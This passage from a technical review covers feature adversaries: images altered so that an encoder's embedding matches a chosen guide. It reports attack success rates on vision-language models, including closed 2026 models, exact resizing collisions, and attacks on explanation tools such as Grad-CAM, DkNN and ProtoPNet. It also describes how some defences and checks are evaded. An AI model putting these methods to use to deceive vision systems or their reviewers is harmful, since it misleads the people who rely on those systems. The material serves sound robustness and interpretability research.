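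The search on Titan counted as successful, and stopped, as soon as the target label came out nearest. In a similar experiment on ImageBind, images from a search that stopped early received the target label 98% of the time, but when a generator drew new pictures from their embeddings, an image classifier never ranked the target first. When the search continued to 100,000 queries, 38% of the generated pictures matched the target. A match close enough to change a label may therefore be too loose to mislead a tool that uses more of the embedding.

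Both groups looked for ways to detect altered images. Salman and colleagues found that adding random noise changed the labels of altered images much more readily than those of ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the attack's success on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. But when they included an approximation of JPEG in the search for altered images, the attack succeeded 88% of the time even after compression. The new images were also much harder to detect by comparing their embeddings before and after blurring, rotation and similar edits.

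### Tests on current vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which then writes about the picture. An attacker can target the encoder alone. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) did this to four open models, using 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. They used a separate language model to judge whether the altered image's caption meant the same as the guide's.

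With a bound of 0.05 (about 13 out of 255), the captions matched for 41% of pairs in Granite-Vision, 26% in FastVLM, 9% in Qwen2.5-VL and 2% in Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the bound raised the rate most in Qwen2.5-VL, to 25%, and left it unchanged in Phi-3.5-Vision. Pushing the embedding away from the original, with no guide to match, changed the caption's meaning at least 93% of the time in every model, so Phi-3.5-Vision's encoder is not stable in general. The search for a match to a particular guide ran for only 50 steps, so the low rates could reflect a weak search as well as a resistant model.

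In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attack and got different results. They matched the guide's features in five open encoders at once and tested the images on models that the search had not used. A trained network generated the initial change, and gradient steps refined it. An attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity of the guide's and the altered image's captions at 0.5 or more out of 1. Each column below covers 1,000 pairs.

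| Model tested | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models (average) | 76.2% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |

In 2015, images altered for one network were usually not assigned the guide image's class by another. Searching across several encoders has largely solved this problem, even for closed models released in 2026. Success still depends heavily on how much each pixel may change. In a version of the attack with three encoders and no learned starting point, average success on the open models fell from 61.6% to 22.5% when the limit was reduced from 16 out of 255 to 8.

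The choice of source and guide seems to matter less. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares successful and failed attacks on 12 open and closed models. On every model, the source and guide were more alike on average in the successful attacks, but only slightly.

Caption tests cannot show whether an attack failed in the encoder or later. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated this by altering 200 photographs to try to make Qwen2.5-VL produce the caption "A coconut." At each stage of the model, they measured how highly its activations ranked the word "coconut" in its vocabulary. At the point where visual features enter the language model, the word had risen in rank for every group of images. By the last layer, it had fallen below its starting rank for the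 images they classed as resistant but remained above it for the 38 susceptible ones. They conclude that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds.

Their data support this only in part. They classed images as resistant because an attack on the encoder alone had worked poorly, and "coconut" had climbed 5,724 places in the susceptible group against 3,619 in the resistant one, so the encoder's output already differed between the groups. The study also covers only one model and one caption. Still, it raises the possibility that the encoder's features may shift towards the target while the model continues to describe the picture correctly. An explanation computed from those features could then describe the encoder accurately but misexplain the model's answer.

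### Different images that reach the model as identical data

Every match so far has been approximate. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, produced exact ones by attacking the step that shrinks a picture before the encoder receives it. Common resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, using whole-number weights. Some patterns of pixel changes cancel out completely in these sums. When a common method called bicubic resampling halves an image, one such pattern across four neighbouring columns is

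$$(1,\; -3,\; 3,\; -1)$$

Multiplying the pattern by 20 changes the pixels by 20 or 60 levels out of 255, and the changes still cancel when the image is resized. Repeating the pattern over several rows draws a visible mark that resizing removes completely. In one pair, one image has three marks and the other has two, so the correct answer to "how many marks?" is different for each, but the model receives bit-for-bit identical input for both.

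Any explanation computed after resizing is therefore the same for both images, or has the same distribution if the procedure is random. The images match before the first layer, so inspecting more layers doesn't help, and saliency maps over the resized picture are also identical. An explanation that states the number of marks must be wrong for one of the two images, even if it describes the model's computation perfectly. Only a tool that reads the original file can tell the images apart.

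If two images have exactly the same embedding, no model built on that embedding can distinguish them, but a close match doesn't guarantee this. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if the embeddings differ at all, some function can tell the two images apart, however high their similarity score. Salman and colleagues wrote that no model built on the embedding could distinguish their matched images, but this doesn't follow because their search produced only close matches.

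Exact collisions are also more limited than feature adversaries, because they can hide a fine pattern but cannot make a car match a chosen dog. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing configurations and could construct collisions in 17, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. They confirmed 45 pairs across three models. They ran 18 of these pairs through a model, and the two images in each pair produced exactly equal scores. Of 200 benchmark images that they first resized to a suitable size, 48 yielded a pair and only 8 had clearly legible marks. Ordinary photographs are rarely a suitable size, and the method does not work when a system skips resizing.

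### What follows for tools that share an encoder

An attack on an encoder can affect tools that the attacker doesn't know about. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues studied this with 18 vision encoders. They pushed an image's features away from their original values without targeting a particular task. In their illustration, this made the encoder's classifier label a horse as a cat and also spoiled the outline that a segmentation tool drew around the horse. An attack designed for segmentation didn't change the "horse" label.

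Suppose a company uses one encoder to caption photographs, retrieve similar ones and list the concepts in each. If someone alters the car photograph so that its embedding matches Max's closely enough, the caption may mention a dog, the retrieved photographs may show dogs and the list may include fur. All three tools use the same altered embedding, so their results are one piece of evidence, though a reviewer could easily count them as three. Some tools may still give correct results if the match is too loose, but agreement among the tools cannot rule out an attack.

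Attacking a shared encoder also takes less computation than attacking the whole model. In the models that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, attacking the encoder took about 100 seconds per image, while a search through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success. If a private product uses a public encoder, an attacker can run the encoder search without access to the rest of the model.

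Running a second encoder on the same photograph is a more independent check, especially if that encoder was trained separately. The check is less useful against an attacker who expects it, since Zhang and colleagues used the same altered images to fool models derived from both a transformer CLIP and a convolutional CLIP.

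## Mathematical reasons why different images can share features

Feature adversaries exist for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which suggests a cause more general than either architecture. Any explanation has to cover why many different images share nearly the same features and why at least one of those images lies very close to the source image.

### How a change in the pixels moves the features

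Close to a given picture $x$, a network behaves almost like a linear map. For a small change $\delta$ to the pixels,

$$\varphi_k(x + \delta) \approx \varphi_k(x) + J_k(x)\,\delta$$

$J_k(x)$, the Jacobian, is the matrix from the earlier formulas, with one row per activation and one column per colour value. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits it into separate directions:

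$$J_k(x) = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of pixel changes and each $u_i$ is a direction in representation space, all of length 1. Moving the picture a distance $t$ along $v_i$ moves the representation a distance $s_i t$ along $u_i$, so the representation moves farther when the singular value $s_i$ is larger. Pixel patterns that don't move the representation make up the null space.

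Counting dimensions gives a minimum size for the null space. Caffenet's FC7 layer has 4,096 activations and the picture has 154,587 colour values, so at least 150,491 dimensions of pixel change leave FC7 unchanged, as far as the approximation holds. The second convolutional layer has more activations than the picture has colour values, so the same count doesn't guarantee that any pixel change leaves that layer unchanged.

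To match a guide, the maker needs a change that satisfies $J_k(s)\,\delta = \Delta$, where $\Delta = \varphi_k(g) - \varphi_k(s)$ is the gap between the two representations. If all 4,096 singular values are above zero, this has a solution for every guide. The shortest one is

$$\delta^* = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{\top}\Delta}{s_i}\, v_i$$

Dividing by $s_i$ makes the required pixel change large when $s_i$ is small. Suppose the gap has length 1 along each of two directions, whose singular values are 100 and 0.01. Closing the first part takes a pixel change of length 0.01, and closing the second takes one of length 100. With colour values from 0 to 1, changing every value in Caffenet's input by 10 out of 255 gives a change of length about 15. An attacker limited to that length could close all of the first part and about 15% of the second, which leaves the representation at 60% of its original distance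 from the guide. So having more inputs than features makes the equations solvable, but the solution may be far too large to hide.

### Many small changes adding up

Consider one feature that sums 10,000 pixels with weights of plus or minus 0.01:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \pm 0.01$$

An attacker can raise the feature by brightening each pixel with a positive weight and darkening each pixel with a negative weight. Changing each pixel by 0.05, about 13 out of 255, raises the feature by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5$.

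That rise is large compared with the feature's normal variation. If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the feature's standard deviation is $0.25 \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 0.25$, so the attack moves it by 20 standard deviations. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by 0.2 standard deviations. The coordinated attack therefore moves the feature $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ times as far, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues with the general idea that small changes accumulate because networks are largely linear.

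The strength of the attack depends heavily on the assumption that pixels vary independently. If every weight were +0.01 and all the pixels brightened and dimmed together, the feature's standard deviation would be 25, and a rise of 5 would be an ordinary fluctuation. The attack produces an unusually large change only when the feature's weights cancel most of the variation found in natural images.

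The example also covers only one feature, whereas a feature adversary has to match thousands at once. If there were 4,096 such features, with weight patterns perpendicular to one another, two unrelated pictures would typically differ by about 0.35 in each feature. Matching them all would take a typical change of 0.23 per pixel, or 58 out of 255, which anyone would notice. Real networks must therefore differ from this simple model in some way that helps the attacker.

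### Testing the linear account

Sabour and colleagues tested whether linearity was enough to explain the matches. They replaced Caffenet with its linear approximation at the source image and looked for the best match under that approximation. The distance to the guide stayed at or above 80% of its original value. The full search reduced it to 50% or less for layers down to the second convolutional one, although the averages reported earlier show that this layer needed a bound of at least 20.

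One likely reason for the shortfall is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the non-linear step in Caffenet, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A unit that is off for the source image has a derivative of zero, so the linear approximation predicts that it will stay off however the pixels change. Suppose the source and the guide switch on entirely different units, equally strongly. Half of the squared distance then comes from units that the linear model can't turn on, so the ratio can't fall below $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 71%. Real photographs share some active units, so this calculation is rough, but its result is close to the observed 80%. The full search doesn't have this limit, and at FC7 its altered images shared only 12% of their active units with the source.

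Salman and colleagues viewed linearity more favourably in their work on transformers. They computed the Jacobian of ImageBind's image encoder at one photograph and found that its singular values agreed with the actual rates at which the embedding changed along the corresponding directions. When they moved in a straight line from an original picture to its altered version, the embedding's similarity to each end changed roughly linearly.

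These results are compatible because the two groups tested the approximation over different distances. Salman and colleagues checked the slope at a point over very short distances, while the 2015 test used the slope at the source to predict the whole path to the guide. A search that takes thousands of small steps recalculates the slope at each one, so it can follow a curved path in short straight pieces. Salman and colleagues report that the singular values differed noticeably between original and altered images, which means that the slope changed along the way. The straight-line test suggests that ImageBind's encoder may also be closer to linear than Caffenet over the distance of an attack. Someone would have to repeat the single-step test on the transformer to settle this.

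### Networks with random weights

Sabour and colleagues also asked whether feature adversaries depend on training. They gave Caffenet random weights and ran the same search. The distance ratios at FC7 differed by at most 2% from those of the trained network, and the ratios at the second convolutional layer were at most 10% greater. Sabour and colleagues suggested that feature adversaries may be a property of the network's architecture.

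This is strong evidence that matching doesn't require learned features. It is weaker evidence that the trained network's matches have the same cause, since two different mechanisms could produce similar ratios. Training still matters because it makes FC7 activations represent things like dogs and cars, which is why a match can change a label or an explanation. In a random network, the activations have no such meaning, so a match between the car and Max would mislead nobody.

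Most theories of adversarial inputs are meant to explain label adversaries in trained networks. They may explain which features a small change can move and why those features matter to the classifier, but the random-weight result suggests that these theories are not needed to explain why different images can have matching features.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks pick up real patterns in the data that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ from pictures to numbers. For two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class,

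$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the 10,000-pixel feature averaged 0.5 higher for dogs than for cars. If its values followed a normal distribution, it would sort about 84% of photographs correctly, so training a classifier only for accuracy would favor using it. Yet changing each pixel by 0.005, or about 1 on a 0-to-255 scale, would raise the feature's value for an average car photograph to the dogs' average.

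Their best evidence comes from training a network on pictures that look mislabelled to a person. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. When they chose the wrong classes at random, a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. When they instead gave all pictures from the same original class the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was still 43.7%. The slight alterations must have carried information that also applies to unaltered photographs.

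Ilyas and colleagues ran a related experiment using what were in effect feature adversaries. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and altered it to minimise the distance between the two pictures' activations in the last layer before the class scores, with no limit on how much it could change. When they used an ordinary network, the result looked more like the starting picture, but they gave it the training picture's label. Networks trained on these images did well on ordinary photographs, even if their architecture differed from the matching network's.

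This seems to conflict with the 2015 finding that other networks usually didn't assign an altered image to the guide's class. Both findings can be true if the guide's pattern carries over only weakly to other networks. The pattern might be too faint to change an existing network's decision about one image, but consistent enough for a new network to learn it from tens of thousands of images.

A theorem in the same paper connects fragility to natural variation. Ilyas and colleagues take two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. An attacker can change an input but pays a price $C$ for the length of the change. If the data have variance $\sigma_i^2$ along the $i$-th of $d$ independent directions, the attack raises the classifier's loss by

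$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2 - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

Directions with little natural variation contribute the most to the loss. For a fixed total variance, the loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. The worked example shows the same mismatch, because a change that is small in pixels is large, at 20 standard deviations, in the units relevant to the feature.

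Useful patterns probably don't explain every adversarial input. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that don't transfer between networks and can't be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenges the theory, by examining the same patterns under self-supervised learning, in which networks train without labels.

### Interference between packed features

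Another theory puts the cause in the way networks store features. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means that it represents more features than that, using directions that overlap slightly. Suppose each feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The later layers' reading of feature $j$ is then

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

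where $h$ is the layer's list of activations. The sum is interference from every other feature. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so it stays small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, choosing the signs so that all their contributions to feature $j$ add up. The arithmetic is the same as in the 10,000-pixel example.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in small artificial networks, vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, but it draws no firm conclusion about how far this explains adversarial inputs in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the test with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and training on adversarial inputs reduced the superposition. But vulnerability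 dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and networks trained on adversarial inputs were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

Stevinson and colleagues made the theory more precise by predicting the attack itself. In a linear network with an encoder $W_e$ and a readout direction $w_c$ for each class $c$, the most efficient change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

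$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Researchers trained small networks to represent many classes in a few dimensions, then compared the predicted adversarial changes with those found by gradient search. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random directions. When the networks had a separate dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

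Evidence from ordinary networks is less direct, because nobody knows all the features such a network represents. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robustly trained ResNet18 image classifiers more accurately, and take this as a sign of less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) instead used SAEs to estimate how many units a layer would need to carry its features without interference. Robust training raised this number in some networks, as much as doubling it for two-class tasks, and lowered it by as much as 60% for ten-class tasks. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, robust training should have lowered it in every network. Both papers measure superposition indirectly, so their disagreement may partly reflect how they measured it.

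A similar weakness can also arise without overlapping features, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification*. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained on data whose underlying features are perpendicular. Gradient descent gives each unit a small "dense mixture", a slight sensitivity to many features at once. An ordinary input contains only a few features and barely activates the mixture, but a small coordinated change along it causes a misclassification, even if the network was trained on unlimited data. So removing the overlap between features might not remove the problem.

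Interference and dense mixtures help explain how a tiny change can have a large effect, but neither explains how one tiny change can set thousands of activations to the values a chosen guide requires.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, concentrate on what networks ignore. For a picture $x$ and a layer $k$, they consider the set of all pictures with exactly the same representation:

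$$\{x^* : \varphi_k(x^*) = \varphi_k(x)\}$$

If a person would assign some of these pictures to a different class, the network is ignoring something that matters.

To explore such sets, they built an image classifier that can run exactly in reverse. Its output has as many numbers as its input. The first 1,000 are the ImageNet class scores, and the rest aren't used for classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the first one's 1,000 class scores. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet18, so it wasn't simply a poor classifier. They also used a gradient search, which they identify as the feature adversary method, to find the same failure in an ordinary ResNet152.

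"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) argues that different images can share features because the usual training objective rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the relevant content. In one test, each handwritten training digit had a single added pixel whose position gave away the class. A standard network made no errors in training. Without the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of test digits, because it had learned to ignore their shapes.

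The altered car shows the network to be too sensitive or too invariant, depending on which image it is compared with. It differs only slightly from the original car photograph but has very different features, while its features nearly match those of Max, a dog. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the difference between excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance as a change of reference. Invariance explains why so many pictures share Max's features, but for one of them to be almost identical to a given car photograph, the network must also be very sensitive in some directions. Fragile patterns and interference provide those directions.

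### From matched features to matched explanations

Whatever causes an exact match, an explanation that uses only the representation at layer $k$ can't tell the two images apart. For a close match, write the explanation as $E(x) = e(\varphi_k(x))$ and suppose that $e$ never changes faster than some rate $L$. For an altered image $\hat{x}$ with source $s$ and guide $g$,

$$\|E(\hat{x}) - E(g)\| \le L\,\|\varphi_k(\hat{x}) - \varphi_k(g)\| = L\,r\,\|\varphi_k(s) - \varphi_k(g)\|$$

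where $r$ is the distance ratio.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $L$. If $e$ is equally sensitive in every direction, a ratio of 0.12 leaves the altered car's explanation at 12% of the original distance from Max's. If $e$ is ten times as sensitive to the small remaining gap as to the difference between the car and Max, the bound rises to 120% and no longer guarantees that the explanation moved closer to Max's. Explanations that change in jumps, such as a list of the three nearest training images, have no finite $L$, because a tiny change in the features can swap one image for another.

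Grad-CAM, a popular kind of saliency map, is a useful case. It takes the grids of activations $A^m$ that the filters of one convolutional layer produce, usually the last one. For a class score $y_c$, it computes a weight for each filter and adds up the weighted grids:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad M_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m A^m\Big)$$

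$Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. Software then stretches the map $M_c$ to the size of the picture and lays it on top.

In a plain chain of layers, the score and its derivatives depend on the picture only through these grids. If the altered car matched Max exactly at this layer, the two Grad-CAM maps for "dog" would be identical. If Max's head were in the upper left of the guide, the map would highlight the upper left of the car photograph, whatever was there. This result is derived from the formula, whereas researchers have actually carried out attacks on saliency maps. If the match is only close, the conclusion is less certain, because the derivatives jump whenever a ReLU in a later layer switches on or off.

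The argument also depends on which layer is matched. A match at a layer before the one Grad-CAM uses carries forward to it, at least approximately. FC7 comes after Grad-CAM's layer, so the convolutional grids can still resemble the car's even when FC7 matches. The Grad-CAM map might then be a mixture that describes neither picture well.

The argument doesn't apply to explanations that use the pixels or earlier layers, such as plain gradient saliency maps, nearest-neighbour searches across all layers, and versions of Grad-CAM that multiply the map by a pixel-level gradient. In networks with connections that skip layers, information can bypass the matched layer, so an explanation that uses the class score may still depend on the car.

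### Whether the explanation is still faithful

An explanation that reports dog-like features in the altered car image is faithful to the network's activations, so a defender of feature-based explanations could reply that the fault lies with the network. But an explanation usually also translates the activations into something a person can understand, and that translation is based on ordinary pictures. Suppose a unit is active on nearly every photograph that contains fur, so an analyst labels it "fur". The unit is also active on the altered car, but that doesn't mean the network detected fur. The unit evidently responds both to fur and to some faint pattern that no person would call fur, so the label never fully described what the unit computes.

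The explanation also leaves out the part of the computation that distinguishes the two pictures. The matched activations came from the visible shape of a dog in Max's picture, but from thousands of tiny pixel changes in the car's, and undoing those changes would restore the car's original label. Someone who asks why the network labeled the car photograph "dog" needs to know this, and can't learn it from the matched layer. The explanation can therefore be faithful to the computation from layer $k$ onwards without explaining the decision about the photograph.

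Ilyas and colleagues argue more broadly that as long as a network relies on fragile patterns that people can't see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Making an explanation readable would mean hiding patterns that the network uses. They therefore expect that good explanations will require changing how networks are trained, as well as how people interpret them.

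## Tests on explanations that point to similar examples

Explanations by example show the user training images, or patches of them, whose representations are close to the input's. Someone who sees the altered car photograph beside three photographs of dogs will probably conclude that something in the car photograph resembles a dog. Sabour and colleagues found that an altered image often shares its nearest neighbours with its guide, but they used neighbours only as a measurement. Other researchers later attacked explanation methods that rely on neighbours and prototypes.

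### Why closeness stands in for resemblance

A nearest-neighbour explanation is simple to produce. Software stores every training image's representation at some layer, computes the new image's representation at the same layer, and displays the few training images whose representations are closest to it.

The prototypes in a network such as ProtoPNet start as vectors with no picture attached. During training, one penalty pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. A step called projection then replaces each prototype with the representation of the nearest patch in that species' training photographs, which gives the prototype a picture. To explain a new decision, the software enlarges the grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values.

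Both procedures rely on the fact that ordinary photographs with similar representations usually look alike, since neither measures what a person sees. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption as an equivalence: two patches must be similar for ProtoPNet exactly when they look similar to a person. The paper argues that otherwise the user would have to make sense of the representation itself, which nobody can do by looking. The equivalence can fail because the network may match patches that look nothing alike, or give very different scores to patches that look the same.

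### Comparing neighbours at every layer

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), the method that Papernot and McDaniel introduced in 2018, replaces the network's own decision with a vote among neighbours. At each layer $\lambda$ it finds the 75 training images whose representations are most similar to the input's and collects their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$. For each candidate class $j$ it counts the neighbours that disagree:

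$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j \,\}\big|$$

It then compares this count with the counts $A$ for a calibration set, several hundred labelled images that took no part in training:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_j$. That value is the prediction's credibility, a score for how well the training data support it.

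In a network with four layers, DkNN collects 300 votes. Suppose an altered picture of a six has 75 neighbours labelled "six" at the first layer and 225 labelled "five" at the other three. DkNN answers "five", because only 75 votes disagree with that label, compared with 225 for "six". If only 4% of the calibration digits had 75 or more dissenting votes, the credibility is 0.04, and a cautious user would reject the answer.

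The neighbours also serve as the explanation. Papernot and McDaniel used them to examine a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard ImageNet classifier labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class showed basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours showed tennis players on green lawns. This change supports their inference that the ball had contributed to the first label. However, they took the neighbours from a single late layer and only from the predicted class, so neighbours chosen this way would match the label even for a feature adversary.

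The full DkNN vote is a stricter check. Papernot and McDaniel tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs, where it changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 percentage points. The benefit against label adversaries depended on the attack. On SVHN, DkNN raised accuracy from 4.7% to 80.5% against an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, but accuracy reached only 17.9% against a more forceful attack.

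They also tried feature adversaries, using the search from Sabour and colleagues to match the first layer. To make the task easier, they chose as the guide the image from another class whose first-layer representation was already closest. The attack changed DkNN's answer for 19.6% of MNIST digits with a bound of 0.3 (about 77 out of 255), and for 70.0% of SVHN images with a bound of 0.1 (about 26 out of 255). The altered images they show are ambiguous or visibly contain the new digit, so neighbours showing that digit would be a fairly reasonable description of them.

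Requiring agreement across layers makes matching harder because an image that matches a guide at one layer also matches it at later layers, but need not match it at earlier ones. An image matched at FC7 can keep the source's neighbours at all the earlier layers. To win the neighbours' vote at every layer by matching a guide, the attacker has to start at the first layer, where activations still follow the pixels closely and small changes have not yet been amplified. Sabour and colleagues' search was also weakest near the input.

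### An attack designed for the vote

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that the attacker does not need to match one guide image. DkNN counts the neighbours' labels, so the neighbours can be any training images of the wrong class, and they only need to outnumber the others in total across the layers.

Their attack picks $m$ training images of one wrong class, those closest to the input at the first layer, and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

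$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{\lambda} \sigma\big(\|\varphi_\lambda(x_i) - \varphi_\lambda(x + \delta)\| - \eta_\lambda\big)$$

Here $\eta_\lambda$ is the average distance from a training image to its 75th neighbour at layer $\lambda$, and $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A training image well inside that distance adds almost nothing to the sum. Bringing it closer therefore changes the sum very little, and the search can instead change the input to gain other votes.

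They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and compared their attack with the one Papernot and McDaniel had used. In the credibility column, the first row gives the average for the ordinary digits, and the other rows give the average for the successful attacks.

| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Match one guide | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 0.08 |
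| Win many neighbours | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| Match one guide | Total length about 3.5 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| Win many neighbours | Total length about 3.5 | 0.6% | 0.38 |

With a bound of 0.3 per pixel, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. Bounds of 0.2 and 0.3 allow each pixel to change by 51 and 77 out of 255, which would be obvious in a photograph. On the digits, these changes mostly spread a faint pattern over the whole picture without changing which digit a person reads. The vote therefore gives less protection than the earlier test suggested.

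Rejecting every answer with a credibility below 0.1 still caught many of the altered digits, though 28% of those at the 0.2 bound passed. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility, so an attack that was designed to do so could probably get more altered digits through.

They display the neighbours of one example, a six that DkNN classifies as a five. Most of its first-layer neighbours are still sixes, but almost all of its last-layer neighbours are fives. Sabour and colleagues' reconstructions had shown the same change with depth. A user can notice the conflict only by looking at earlier layers too, because the last layer alone shows a convincing set of fives. Neither pair of researchers attacked the vote on large photographs, which have many more pixels to adjust, so the vote could be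 easier to fool there.

### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

ProtoPNet compares patches at only one layer, so a false match can't be exposed by comparing earlier layers. Hoffmann and colleagues trained three versions of it on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. For a correctly classified photograph, they chose a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. They then searched for noise that would lower the prototype's similarity score at that place and raise it at another, while changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

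Because the similarity score rises as the distance to the prototype falls, the experiment is a feature-adversary attack on a single patch, with a stored prototype as the guide. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. The noise was too faint to notice and the predicted species stayed correct, so neither the image nor the label showed that anything was wrong.

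To measure how often this works, they tested the five highest-scoring prototypes for each of 200 photographs and counted a success if they could move any of the five to another place. The success rate was 99.5% for the version built on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for ResNet-34. The test is lenient, since moving one prototype in five is enough and the new place may be right beside the old one. The results show that matches are easy to move, but not that they usually end up somewhere absurd. Training on adversarially altered photographs cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

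The match on the stomach is faithful to the model, because the network computed that score and used it, but it is inaccurate about the photograph, which shows feathers there and no head.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports that a prototype network trained on images of ballots was as vulnerable as ordinary networks to attackers without access to the weights. One hope had been that prototype networks would be harder to attack, because an attacker would have to falsify the explanation as well as the label. The comparison uses only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the displayed prototypes would have exposed the attack.

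### Compression that the explanation does not show

Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment used JPEG compression instead of crafted noise. They chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves marks that people barely notice. They left the photographs of the other species unchanged. After training, they compared the network's scores on test photographs of the compressed species with and without the compression.

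Similarity scores dropped sharply when the marks were absent, although the two versions look alike to a person. The drop was uneven enough that different prototypes scored highest, and accuracy also fell.

| Network behind ProtoPNet | Test images compressed as in training | Original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

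The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both columns, so the whole drop comes from the species whose photographs were compressed. If those species make up half of the test photographs, accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to associate compression marks with those species.

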